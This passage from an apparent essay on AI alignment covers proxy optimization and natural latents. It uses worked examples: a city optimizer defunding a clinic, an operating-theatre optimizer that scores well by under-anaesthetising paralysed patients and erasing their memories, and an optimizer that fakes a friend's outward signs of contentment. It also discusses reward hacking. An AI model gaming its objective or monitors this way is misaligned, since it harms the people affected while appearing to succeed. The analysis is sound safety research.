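The theorem assumes that the cost function increases with every attribute, so it excludes details that cost nothing to keep and details that help the machine raise its score. It concerns only what happens eventually and gives no rate. It also requires a low enough floor for the attributes, which the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a serious gap. In his example, two attributes x and y have floors of zero and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy always ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. Someone who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, ends up worse off, but someone who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, ends up slightly better off, even though the example satisfies compactness.

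Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. It fails for any utility function with a lower limit on how bad things can get, but optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a worst possible state. Passing the same x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1 violates compactness but doesn't change which states are better than which, so the optimizer makes the same mistake as before.

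He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. The condition requires only a ranking of states, and combined with the first result it guarantees that optimization eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the city example, a law guaranteeing the clinic at least 0.3 units would satisfy the condition, because the process would end at (9.7, 0.3) with a true value of 1.07, below the initial 1.39. A guarantee of 0.5 units would not, because the process would end at 1.56. Whether a detail meets the condition therefore depends on whether the world would be worse than it is today if the optimizer reduced that detail as far as it could. This is plausibly true of many of the things people care about most, though the theorem cannot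 establish it.

### Indifference and the incentive to remove a detail

An optimizer can be indifferent to a detail or have an incentive to remove it. While the city has idle money, its optimizer gains nothing by changing the clinic. Once the money runs out, every cut to the clinic raises the score.

Cross and colleagues' definition separates the two situations. They call a target function catastrophic to a given degree if every optimizer brings the true value down to that level as optimizing power grows. In a finite world, that requires every top-scoring state to be that bad. With the three records, 32,768 states have the winning code, and if some of them have the right private bits, the objective is not catastrophic in this sense. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer could still choose a bad state. In the city, only one state has the highest score, with ten units for lighting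 and nothing for the clinic, so every optimizer with enough power ends up close to it.

An optimizer with an incentive to remove a detail will give up any amount of it for any gain in its score, because the detail has no weight in that score. It would close the clinic to buy one more light bulb. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if designers can assume only that a machine improves its score, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, because in the worst case it gives up a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute to gain a tiny amount of a mentioned one. Their more useful results require the assumption that the machine never destroys resources without using them.

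The definition of a natural latent does not settle which situation applies, because mediation is a statement about probabilities, not causes. Lighting and clinic budgets might have varied independently for decades because there was always money to spare, then traded off one for one as soon as there was none. Whether two parts of the world compete for money, energy or space is a causal fact, and it may not show up in the data until something starts using up the slack.

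Indifference is still dangerous for details that need upkeep. A clinic can fail because no one repairs the roof, even if no one attacks it. Indifference is also dangerous for anything valued for being the original, because an indifferent optimizer may rebuild a thing if that is slightly more convenient than leaving it alone. It is less dangerous for details that are hard to reach or that persist without upkeep, as a patient's hidden awareness under anaesthesia might.

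The optimizer will have an incentive to preserve some details. If the city's electricians rely on the clinic to stay healthy, the optimizer will fund it enough to keep them working. It would not fund treatment for patients who don't work on the street lights, so it would preserve only the part of the clinic that raises the score.

### The case of boredom

A search can also remove something people value without competing for any resource. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined a mind with nearly all human values but not boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. The mind finds one highly optimized experience and replays it forever.

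Suppose the observables are the moments of a life and the objective is the quality of each moment. We can tell how good the life is from any one moment, so the summary includes quality. Novelty is a relation between moments. As with the two switches and the lamp, we cannot tell from one moment alone whether it repeats another, so a summary of what can be learned from each moment on its own leaves novelty out. The replayed life gets a perfect score at every moment. If the experience is fixed in advance, there is no uncertainty about any moment, and both natural latent conditions hold trivially.

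Yudkowsky argues that most optimizers would do something like this, exploring only as much as helps them find a good option and then spending nearly all their time exploiting the best one they had found. An observer who checked during the exploration phase would see a mind that tried many different things and looked curious, just as someone who checked the city's optimizer early would see a well-funded clinic.

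He concludes that losing any one of several dimensions of value would leave the future worthless, although he adds that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the general argument behind this in *An even deeper atheism*. Among ordinary states, a slightly wrong objective may track the right one closely. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, where the connection can break down, so the best state by the wrong objective may be no better than a random one. Carlsmith notes that this argument is not airtight without an explanation of when and why the connection breaks. In the city, it breaks when the idle money runs out. If the money never ran out, an optimizer with the same objective would have no reason to harm the clinic.

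Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of small change and may not represent small changes in general. He adds that some of his friends would be happy with an endlessly repeated optimal experience, so for them the replayed life loses little or nothing. The value range at a fixed latent therefore depends on whose values one uses, and two people who agree about every fact and share every latent can disagree about whether the same summary leaves out something essential.

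### When the loss stays bounded

The theorem describes a machine with a fixed objective and unlimited power, acting on details that all require resources. Several things can keep the loss small in less extreme conditions.

If the value ranges are small, the loss is small. Suppose designers score each latent value by the worst V among its possible states, and the optimizer reaches the latent value with the highest score. Let λ° be the latent value of the best state overall. That state is better than the worst state at λ° by at most R(λ°), and the worst state at λ° is no better than the worst state the optimizer could end up in. The optimizer therefore loses at most R(λ°), whichever state it ends up in. If designers score by the average V instead, the loss is at most the sum of the ranges at λ° and at the latent value the optimizer reaches. So a natural latent that captures nearly everything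 people care about makes a good target, even though it ignores most of the world.

The guarantee depends on the range of the true value over every state the optimizer can reach. Suppose the clinic's funding has always been between 1.5 and 2.5 units. With lighting held fixed, the true value has varied by only 0.51, and a designer might conclude that the clinic hardly matters. But if the optimizer can cut the funding to zero, the range is infinite. Past experience shows only how much value varies when the details stay as they usually are.

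How badly an optimizer does also depends on whether people would accept more of one thing in exchange for less of another. The table below compares four true-value functions for the same city, where the optimizer eventually spends all ten units on lighting.

| True value | At the start (2, 2) | Best affordable | All on lighting (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| √a + √b | 2.83 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
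| the smaller of a and b | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| ln a + ln b | 1.39 | 3.22 | falls without limit |

If lighting fully replaces the clinic, ignoring the clinic does no harm. With square roots, the city ends up better off than at the start but short of the best outcome. The last two rows are disasters because people need some of both. The danger therefore depends on whether people value anything that works like the last two rows, where plenty of one good cannot make up for having none of another. To most people, survival, freedom from agony and being treated as a person seem to work that way, though plenty of other things probably don't.

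A proxy that includes every attribute does better, but it has to give each a reasonable weight. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about. Maximizing such a proxy can be catastrophic only if some state on the Pareto frontier (the states where one cannot raise any attribute without lowering another) is catastrophic. In the city, the frontier includes (9.9, 0.1). The proxy ln a + 0.01 ln b includes the clinic, but maximizing it leads almost exactly to that state, with a true value of −0.02. A weight of 0.1 gives 2.11, and a weight of 0.5 gives 3.10, close to the maximum of 3.22. A tenfold error in the weight lowers the value here without destroying it, which suggests that value is less fragile to wrong weights than to complete omission.

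Cross and colleagues also show that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, where the proxy matches people's judgments of three of the four settings but gives its highest score to the one that makes the trains crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single such error would still be enough. This shows that such a proxy can exist, but not that training tends to produce one. A natural latent does not permit this kind of mistake, because it cannot single out one state from the many that share its value. Its errors are broader and more predictable, so designers have a better chance of finding them in advance.

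Limiting an optimizer's capability also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares agents that know nothing about the world with agents that know it well and pursue the wrong goal. An untrained robot falls over and does no harm, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than the ignorant agent would achieve. It gives conditions under which a capable enough agent with virtually any fixed objective over outcomes will cause one, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. An agent with the right amount of capability avoids the catastrophe and brings real gains. In the city, such an optimizer could reach (8, 2) and go no further.

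Marklund and colleagues also note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign. That may be because most objectives are nearly good enough, or because the systems still had a spare resource that hid the conflict. In the budget example, the early record would look the same either way, so we can't tell from the record alone which explanation is right.

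More information about preferences has limited use when an objective depends only on a natural latent. Designers can rank the eight codes carefully, but the ranking contains no information about which private bits matter. They would have to add something besides the latent to the objective, or restrict the search, for instance by sampling from ordinary actions or penalizing large impacts.

A floor protects a quantity, such as the clinic's budget, but not particulars, such as which nurse a patient sees. A law guaranteeing half a unit of clinic funding would keep some clinic open, but the optimizer could close the present one and open a cheaper one next door. Lighting would improve and clinic funding would stay at its legal minimum, but a patient who had seen the same nurse for twenty years would lose the relationship she valued.

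## What one person feels, when few outward signs show it

The patient's bond with her nurse would show in the appointment book, but how she feels on the day the nurse leaves may show only in her face, and she may hide it. Wentworth wrote about this kind of value in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want a friend to be happy, not just to believe that she is. Her happiness is a latent in their model of the world, something they infer from her smile and voice but never observe, and they care about its true value rather than their estimate of it. More evidence of the usual kind may not settle whether she is happy, because a smiling face can be a "rictus grin". *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a shorter restatement, lists a person's inner experience of happiness among the data that nobody can acquire.

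Wentworth illustrates the danger with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. The person notices only if a picture happens to include mass graves, and then ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news. Similarly, an AI that learned from pictures of someone's friends might end up producing smiles. Observing the person's choices would not solve the problem either. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet, but his choices don't affect them, so they can't reveal that he cares.

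Natural latents offer a possible way around this, because they depend on the structure of the world and not on anyone's ranking of pictures. In the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, one commenter described a practical consequence of the theorem that a mediator determines any redundant latent. An AI that shares a person's predictions could make observations, and the person could in principle work out what they care about from the AI's latents without seeing those observations. But the commenter added that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine, even approximately.

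Another commenter pointed out a problem that good sensors would not solve. If "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is bad" may well be one too, and a trained network could contain any mixture of the two. A researcher looking for "good" inside the network would have to separate them. The commenter guessed this would be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for human values.

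Suppose a friend hides her grief so well that her face, her voice and her letters all suggest contentment. Each sign reveals the appearance of contentment, and the signs have nothing else in common. The appearance is therefore an exact natural latent over the signs, even though she is grieving. An optimizer with this latent as its goal would get a perfect score from a friend who had learned to hide everything.

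### One channel in ten

The sensor objection is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a monitor follows a patient during surgery through ten channels, such as heart rate, breathing and the movement of each limb. Let the patient be aware with probability 1/4, which is far too high for a real operation but convenient for arithmetic. Before anyone looks at the monitor, the uncertainty about awareness A is

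H(A) = ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Only the tenth channel, the movement of one hand, responds to awareness, and it does so without error. The other nine behave the same way whether the patient is aware or not, so

H(A | X10) = 0, but H(A | X1) = ... = H(A | X9) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Reading all nine of these channels together still leaves the full 0.81 bits of uncertainty about awareness, so awareness is not redundant. It fails even the weak condition, because the channel left out could be the hand. Grouping the channels does not help, although grouping the rolls of a die did. If we split the channels into two groups of five, the group without the hand still leaves 0.81 bits.

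A natural latent over the ten channels would keep the information they all share and drop the hand's signal. An AI could predict all ten channels as well as anyone while treating the hand's movement as a random twitch that happens one time in four. Its latents would not need to include anything corresponding to awareness, so the translation theorem could not help a person who cared about awareness.

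### Awake under a paralysing drug

A general anaesthetic usually combines a drug that removes consciousness with pain relief. Anaesthetists often add a neuromuscular blocking drug, which paralyses the muscles. If the first drug doesn't work well enough while the patient is paralysed, the patient is awake but cannot show it.

The UK's Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) is the largest study of accidental awareness under general anaesthesia. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) reports that NAP5 found awareness in about 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with a neuromuscular blocking drug and 1 in 136,000 without one. Only patients who had received the drug suffered psychological trauma. Patients found the paralysis more distressing than any pain, because they recognised pain, but being unable to move was new to them and felt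 like entombment. Some later developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

Part of this seventeenfold difference probably arises because a patient who stirs warns the anaesthetist, who can then deepen the anaesthetic. Blocking drugs don't wake patients up, but *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, which compared patients who had been aware with matched controls, notes that paralysis prevents the reflex movements that would otherwise reveal awareness. In that study, the odds of awareness were 4.64 times as high with blocking drugs, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 1.19 to 18.04.

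NAP5 counted spontaneous reports, so it missed patients who forgot the experience or never mentioned it. The 2025 review *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* compares NAP5's overall rate with those from studies that interview every patient with standard questions after surgery. The isolated forearm technique detects awareness without relying on memory. An anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before giving the blocking drug, so the drug doesn't reach the forearm and the patient can squeeze a hand when asked. *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, gives a rate of about 5% just after the breathing tube is inserted, with higher rates in younger patients.

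| How researchers look for awareness | How often they find it |
|---|---|
| Collecting spontaneous reports (NAP5) | 1 in 19,600 |
| Interviewing patients afterwards | about 1 in 1,000, or more in some studies |
| Asking for a hand squeeze just after intubation | about 1 in 20 |

These rates measure different things. A squeeze shows that the patient heard the request and acted on it, but not that she was in pain or afraid. The test also covers only one stimulating moment, not the whole operation. Still, the review reports that patients rarely remember being conscious during anaesthesia, so a study that relies on memory will miss most of these cases.

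The isolated forearm is a real version of the tenth channel. Paralysis disables nearly every muscle at once, so the anaesthetist has to keep one channel open. Heart rate and tears remain as signs, but they also change for many other reasons.

Suppose an optimizer runs the operating theatre, and its score depends on what the usual monitors agree on: the patient lies still, her blood pressure is steady, and she makes no complaint afterwards. A patient in dreamless sleep and a patient who feels buried alive can both produce a perfect score, so the value range at this latent is enormous. The optimizer may also have an incentive to move towards the worse state. Anaesthetic drugs tend to lower blood pressure, and anaesthetists sometimes lighten the anaesthetic when pressure falls, which is a recognised risk factor for awareness. An optimizer that gave less anaesthetic and more of the blocking drug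 would get a steadier blood pressure and a stiller patient, and it could prevent complaints by adding a drug that stops memories from forming.

*Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder*, a trial protocol, estimates that 3.3% to 7.4% of ventilated patients who receive blocking drugs in emergency departments and survive later remember being aware while paralysed, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% of patients in operating rooms. The researchers consider longer-acting blocking drugs a critical risk, so they planned to enrol 3,090 patients at five hospitals and make a short-acting drug the default, so that patients would spend less time unable to signal.

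### Covert awareness after a brain injury

Doctors usually judge awareness after a severe brain injury by asking the patient to do something, such as move a hand. To respond, the patient must be awake, want to move and have working muscles at the time of the examination. *Consciousness in Neurocritical Care Cohort Study Using fMRI and EEG (CONNECT-ME)*, a study protocol, notes that doctors wrongly classify many patients as vegetative for this reason. The mistake can be fatal, since about 70% of deaths in neurological intensive care follow a decision to withdraw life support. A patient who dies after a mistaken prognosis can't recover and show that it was wrong.

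Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) looked for awareness in the brain instead. They studied 104 consecutive patients in one intensive care unit who had recent brain injuries and did not respond to spoken commands. They asked the patients to move their hands, recorded their brains' electrical activity by electroencephalography (EEG), and used machine learning to look for responses to the commands. They found responses in 16 patients (15%), at a median of four days after the injury. Half of these 16 could follow commands before they left the hospital, compared with 26% of the others. After a year, 7 of the 16 (44%) could function independently for at least eight hours, compared with 12 of the 84 others whom they could assess (14%).

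Other methods give similar or higher rates. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* reports that a portable device that measures brain activity with light detected responses to commands in 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, cites recent evidence that up to one in four patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, the current name for the vegetative state, may be able to change their brain activity on request.

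Some of these positive results are false. Claassen, quoted by Columbia University Irving Medical Center, warns that a poorly designed test or analysis can cause an artifact to be mistaken for brain activation. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) applied ten published EEG analyses to recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Three of the analyses classified 14% to 23% of the first group of patients as positive, with similar rates in a second group. Claassen's method had much lower rates, 6.9% in the first group and 3.4% in the second. At those rates, we would expect about three to seven of his sixteen positive results to be false. But the patients who tested positive recovered better, which suggests that many of the results were genuine.

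The tests also miss some patients who are aware. Hawkins describes a study that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. When the researchers asked patients to imagine a movement, one woman showed no response, but after she recovered, she reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. In another fMRI study, some patients who had shown signs of awareness at the bedside showed no response in the scanner. Awareness can therefore appear only in behaviour in one patient and only in a scan in another.

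Part of the problem is that observers miss signs that are there. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes a camera system that tracks small facial movements after a spoken command. It detected eye-opening in comatose patients 4.1 days earlier than clinicians did, and in 30 patients rather than 25. Awareness was present in the face as well as the brain, but the movements were too small for the bedside examination to detect. Better sensors can therefore reveal, through several channels, a state that seemed private.

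Hawkins argues that doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, whatever the tests show, and should strongly consider pain relief for all of them. In the terms of the previous section, this resembles scoring the shared signs by the worst state they could conceal. But drugs that relieve pain can also reduce alertness and interfere with rehabilitation. Hawkins also thinks fear and existential distress may be the deeper problem, and painkillers would do little to relieve them.

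### Moods that show in many places

Anaesthesia and brain injury are extreme cases, and most feelings produce far more outward signs. A friend who has been sad for a month sleeps badly, answers messages late, leaves food on her plate and laughs less. Each sign is weak evidence of her sadness, but there are many of them.

Suppose the friend is sad with probability 1/4, so the uncertainty is again 0.81 bits. Each sign appears 60% of the time if she is sad and 40% of the time if she is not, and the signs are independent given her mood. One sign leaves 0.79 bits of uncertainty and nine leave 0.64, so a few weak signs reveal little about her mood. Fifty signs leave only about 0.2 bits, enough to guess her mood correctly about 94% of the time, and two hundred leave almost none. If we sort several hundred such signs into two large batches, each batch reveals her mood, and the batches are independent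 given her mood. Her sadness is then an approximate natural latent over the two batches.

This defence of natural abstractions works well for ordinary moods that last long enough to affect many things. Anyone close to her could infer such a mood, and an AI that predicted her behaviour well would have to represent it. But the defence relies on the signs being independent. If one cause can suppress them all, two hundred signs are no better than one. A blocking drug suppresses every sign that depends on the muscles, and a decision to hide her feelings can suppress every sign her friends see.

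An optimizer could also break the link between the mood and its signs. If its goal is the latent variable that her messages and meals share, it can score well by making her happier, or by making her sleep well, eat properly and answer messages on time while she is still sad. Her outward signs would be consistent and the score would be the same in either case. As with the city's clinic, past data would not reveal the problem.

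### States that many parts of the brain reveal

If the observables are parts of the brain rather than outward signs, an inner state hidden from other people could still be redundant across those parts. According to global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness, the brain makes conscious content available to many of its systems at once. If so, separate regions would each carry information about that content, and awareness could be a natural latent over those regions even in a patient who cannot move.

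Some evidence from unresponsive patients fits this picture. Hawkins recounts a 2006 case in which researchers asked a woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her house. Her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Cruse, Chennu and colleagues, 2012) reports on a man whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over twelve years. When he was asked to try to move his left and right hands, EEG from just four places on his scalp provided evidence that he was trying.

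These cases also show that hidden feelings can be real, and so can sensibly be valued. Wentworth points out that people can value things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts, and that an AI could not know what to do with such a value. But when a woman later explains that she had understood and tried to comply, or a patient squeezes a hand below a tourniquet, it shows that the latent variable in other people's models corresponded to a real feeling that the usual sensors had missed.

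Looking inside the brain therefore reveals some states that behaviour doesn't show, but one limit is that researchers don't agree on which parts to examine. Hawkins describes a dispute over whether feeling pain requires the cortex, the brain's outer layer, or whether deeper structures are enough. The right choice depends on which processes amount to feeling something, and that is unsettled.

Detecting that someone is aware is also easier than finding out what the experience is like. The tests for covert awareness check whether the brain responds to a command, which is a yes-or-no result. A woman who passes might be calm, bored, or terrified that her family will agree to switch off the ventilator. If the difference between these states depends on a pattern that no single brain region reveals, a latent over the regions would include her awareness but not whether she is terrified.

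Even a perfect latent over one brain protects a person only if the optimizer's goal refers to that brain. A goal that covers a hospital or a country would normally use observables on that scale, which leave out what is in one patient's mind. Someone would have to decide in advance to include a separate latent for every mind, including minds that nobody had yet recognised as conscious.

### Character over a life

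We can also divide a person up by time. If the observables are long stretches of her life, her character is a reasonable candidate for a natural latent, because almost any year would show that she is patient, quick to laugh and bad at accepting help. Suppose she is cheerful on 80% of days. By the same arithmetic as for the die, we could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points from 500 days, and a different 500 days would give nearly the same answer. Moods carry over from one day to the next, so neighbouring stretches would still share some information, but stretches several years apart would be close to independent given her character.

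An optimizer that preserved a person's character would preserve much of what people mean when they say they love her. It would keep her temperament and sense of humour, which friends recognise even after ten years apart. It would probably also keep her long-standing loyalties, since those show in almost any year.

The latent would leave out her individual days. An optimizer could replace the afternoon when she sat alone and forgave her father with a typical afternoon without changing the latent. A simulation built from her character could likewise generate a thousand plausible afternoons without including that one. Losing an ordinary Tuesday might matter little, but people often care most about a few days that were unlike the rest.

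Some experiences change a person enough to enter the latent. Patients who remember being awake and paralysed during surgery may have nightmares for years, so any long stretch of their lives afterwards would provide evidence of what happened. The private experience becomes redundant, but only through the damage it does. A summary of those years could include the nightmares and still leave out what the experience was like.

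The hardest case for all these replies is an experience that is intense, brief and soon forgotten. Suppose a patient is awake and terrified for three minutes after the anaesthetist inserts the breathing tube. The drugs have paralysed her, so her behaviour doesn't show her terror, and nobody records her brain activity. She wakes with no memory of the terror, and her mood and character are unchanged. *General Anesthesia* says such experiences may leave implicit memories, which influence people without their knowing, but suppose this one leaves none. Activity in parts of her brain reflected her terror during those three minutes, but no summary of her behaviour, her later brain activity or her life would include it.

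Some people will say that little was lost, since her life afterwards is no worse. Others will say that terror is bad for a person while she feels it, whether or not anyone finds out. We can test which view we hold by imagining a choice before surgery between a drug that prevents the three minutes of terror and one that erases the memory of them afterwards, with the same price and medical risks. Anyone who prefers the first drug cares about the terror itself, which the second drug would remove from every later record, including the patient's own memory.

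## Irreplaceable individuals and rare facts

The patient's three minutes of terror left no trace because drugs hid them and then wiped them from her memory. Many other details drop out of a summary simply because they belong to only one thing in the world.

In an online discussion of natural abstractions, Wentworth remarked that if a catastrophe destroyed the Earth and left a single tree, much of the tree's genetic sequence would not be a natural abstraction, because it would not help anyone predict anything far away. While many genetically similar trees exist, someone who has studied one grove can predict the genes it shares with another. The surviving tree would have the same genes as before, but much of its sequence would stop being a natural abstraction because the other trees were gone.

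Whether a summary keeps the last tree's genome depends, as before, on how one divides the world. Every living cell of the tree holds a copy, so a summary of what its branches have in common would contain the sequence. But a goal for a whole planet would normally use observables much larger than a branch. The tree would fall within only one of them, so a summary of what they have in common would omit the sequence.

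### Dogs in general and one dog

Wentworth and Lorell use dogs to distinguish general properties from particular facts. One dog is an unreliable guide to dogs in general, since it may have three legs, so they take two large batches of randomly chosen dogs, of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 each. Either batch gives a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, and the batches are nearly independent given those properties. The general properties are therefore an approximate natural latent. They include far more than anyone keeps in mind, such as the typical dog genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. They leave out that one dog lost a leg last winter, sleeps on the third stair and barks at only one postman, all details her owner would mention if she went missing.

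Between the typical genome and the third stair lie traits that some dogs have and most lack. Whether a batch reveals that such a trait exists depends on how common the trait is:

| How common the trait is | Chance that a batch of 1,000 dogs includes it |
|---|---|
| 1 dog in 100 | 99.996% |
| 1 dog in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 dog in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 dog in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A trait that becomes rarer from the first row to the last gradually drops out of the summary. Larger batches would delay this, but no batch size would preserve a trait that only one dog has, because at most one batch can contain that dog.

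People often value a thing more as it becomes rarer. A birdwatcher who ignores one sparrow among millions may spend years protecting the last hundred birds of another species. Rarity alone doesn't make a thing valuable, since a misprinted gas bill may be unique and nobody wants it. But when details that people already care about become rare, a summary tends to leave them out at about the time people value them most. A friend is rare from the start, because there is only one of her.

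### Redrawing the records

If an optimizer replaces the three records' private bits with fresh random draws and holds the code at 101, the latent stays the same, and so does any score based on it. Each record has 5 private bits, so it matches its original with probability 1/32. All three match with probability 1/32,768, and the chance that at least one matches is about 9%.

Real individuals differ in many more than five ways. If dogs vary on thirty independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, a random replacement has less than one chance in a billion of matching the original on all thirty. It will match on about half by chance and be just as typical a dog, so a stranger would see nothing wrong.

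For some kinds of value, a lucky match would be enough. The doctor who needs to know about a penicillin allergy would be satisfied if the new draw happened to restore the right bit. But someone who values a particular thing wants that very thing to continue. Even a match on every bit would not satisfy her, because a perfect forgery of a letter is still not the letter that her father wrote. A summary that kept all 18 bits of the three records would be the same for the originals and for perfect forgeries, unless the observables included the records' history. A larger summary can therefore preserve rare content, but it does not automatically protect a particular thing from being replaced by a duplicate.

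### Whether replacement is a loss

Probability theory cannot settle whether the world is worse after such a replacement. Philosophers have debated this question mostly about animals. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, discusses it in a text in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011). The replaceability argument holds that killing an animal painlessly is not wrong if it is replaced by another that would not otherwise have lived and whose life is equally pleasant. It relies on what Singer calls the total view, which adds up the pleasure in the world regardless of who has it. On that view it is "as if sentient beings are receptacles of something valuable", and breaking one does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Singer warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a conscious being. He also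 points out that the argument wouldn't justify eating meat from factory farms, even if it were valid for animals with pleasant lives.

Tom Regan, who argued for animal rights, objected that this treats individuals as mere receptacles for value. In his view, anyone who is the "subject of a life" has a value of their own that does not depend on how pleasant their experiences are and that a successor cannot replace. *Jamieson on (pp. 127-131)*, a set of course notes, contrasts the two philosophers on whether people may eat animals that lived happily and died painlessly. Singer answers "perhaps", because a utilitarian cares about total value, not about which individuals have it. Regan answers no, because he holds that an animal's right to life is as strict as a person's, and nobody thinks it permissible to kill and eat a woman because she had a happy life.

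*Regan Answered*, a utilitarian reply, asks what would be inaccurate about seeing beings as receptacles for two kinds of value, their own worth as well as their pleasures. Both would then count toward the total. But if every dog has the same worth, killing one and breeding another still leaves the total unchanged, so this doesn't answer Regan's complaint. The reply also raises a harder problem for Regan, who has to explain what makes someone the same individual over time. Anyone who wants an optimizer to protect particular individuals would face this problem too, for instance when deciding whether a patient with advanced dementia is still the woman her family remembers.

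Singer does not think that everyone is replaceable. Self-aware beings have hopes for their own future, which death defeats and the birth of somebody else does not fulfil. He once drew a fairly clear line between such beings and those that are merely conscious. In an online exchange hosted by the National Humanities Center (2011), he said that he had come to see differences of degree instead, partly because of studies suggesting that scrub jays anticipate the future. He added that our judgments about killing should reflect those differences. An objective that depends only on a natural latent over large groups gives the same score after a hen, a scrub jay or a person is replaced, so it permits replacement even where Singer resists it.

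Another way to block the argument is to limit what counts as a consequence. *Against Animal Replaceability* proposes that the consequences of a sequence of actions cannot be consequences of the separate actions in it. Killing one animal and breeding another are two actions, so the new animal's pleasant life doesn't justify the killing. This may restrain a farmer who judges each action separately, but it wouldn't restrain an optimizer that compares whole plans by the states they lead to, because it never assesses the killing separately.

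### Cohen's defence of existing things

The Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen extended the concern from living beings to anything valuable. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is of value, even when something of greater value could replace it. This "conservatism" is an attitude to valuable things, and Cohen remained a socialist. A person may value something as the particular valuable thing it is, not only for how much value it has. She may also value it because of its special relation to her, as with the table where her children learned to write. Cohen touches more briefly on a third idea, that we should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to our wishes.

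Cohen admits that conservatives accept less value overall to avoid giving up valuable things that already exist. He calls conservatism an expensive taste for this reason, in a passage quoted by the philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008). The bias is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes in its review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay. But Cohen does not say how strong it should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far practice should honour that truth when it conflicts with others. Anyone who wanted to build his view into a machine's objective would therefore have to choose the strength of the bias themselves.

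Philosophers who share the intuition disagree about what justifies it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations, which he calls existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism. He finds problems with the first two and suggests that the third, which considers how a choice affects the object, can solve them. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues that certain properties directly warrant conserving whatever has them. On that account, the reason to keep an old oak is something about the oak, not that we happen to have it now. The paper claims that this avoids status quo bias, the habit of preferring whatever already exists.

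### What an impersonal consequentialist can say

Someone who judges outcomes only by the total good in them, whoever enjoys it, can resist all of this. We call a forest healthy when it continually replaces its trees, and few of us wish that our great-grandparents' generation had stayed on in our place. On this view, a resampled world with as many dogs, living equally good lives with owners who love them as much, has lost nothing. The sceptic at Philosophy, et cetera grants that we wouldn't want a world in which we had even better relationships with completely different people, but argues that this only shows how love distorts our preferences. The distortion may be fortunate, but it isn't strictly rational, and Cohen turns it into a principle that applies even to things nobody is personally attached to. Replacement does cause grief and disruption, but a consequentialist can count them in her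 total like any other harm.

This is a coherent position, and natural latents suit it better than they suit Cohen's. Average well-being can usually be estimated from either of two large batches of people, so it is the sort of quantity a natural latent keeps. Anyone who cares only about such averages loses nothing when an optimizer redraws the individuals.

A consequentialist who cares about total suffering has as much reason as Regan to worry about a summary that leaves out the few people who suffer most, even if she doesn't mind who they are. Suppose that everyone has a little discomfort, and that one person in 10,000 also has a condition ten thousand times as bad. That condition accounts for half the population's suffering, yet about nine in ten batches of 1,000 people would include nobody who has it.

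*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating properties other than welfare, such as historical significance, as valuable in themselves. A new building on the site of an old one lacks that history, so replacing the old one makes the outcome worse, even without any special bias towards existing things. The article acknowledges that this may not explain every intuition, since we seem to have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote them. Historical significance is often a fact about one object's past, so a summary of what many buildings have in common would omit it. A consequentialist who takes this route therefore has the same objection to natural latents as the conservative.

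### Weitzman's theory of diversity

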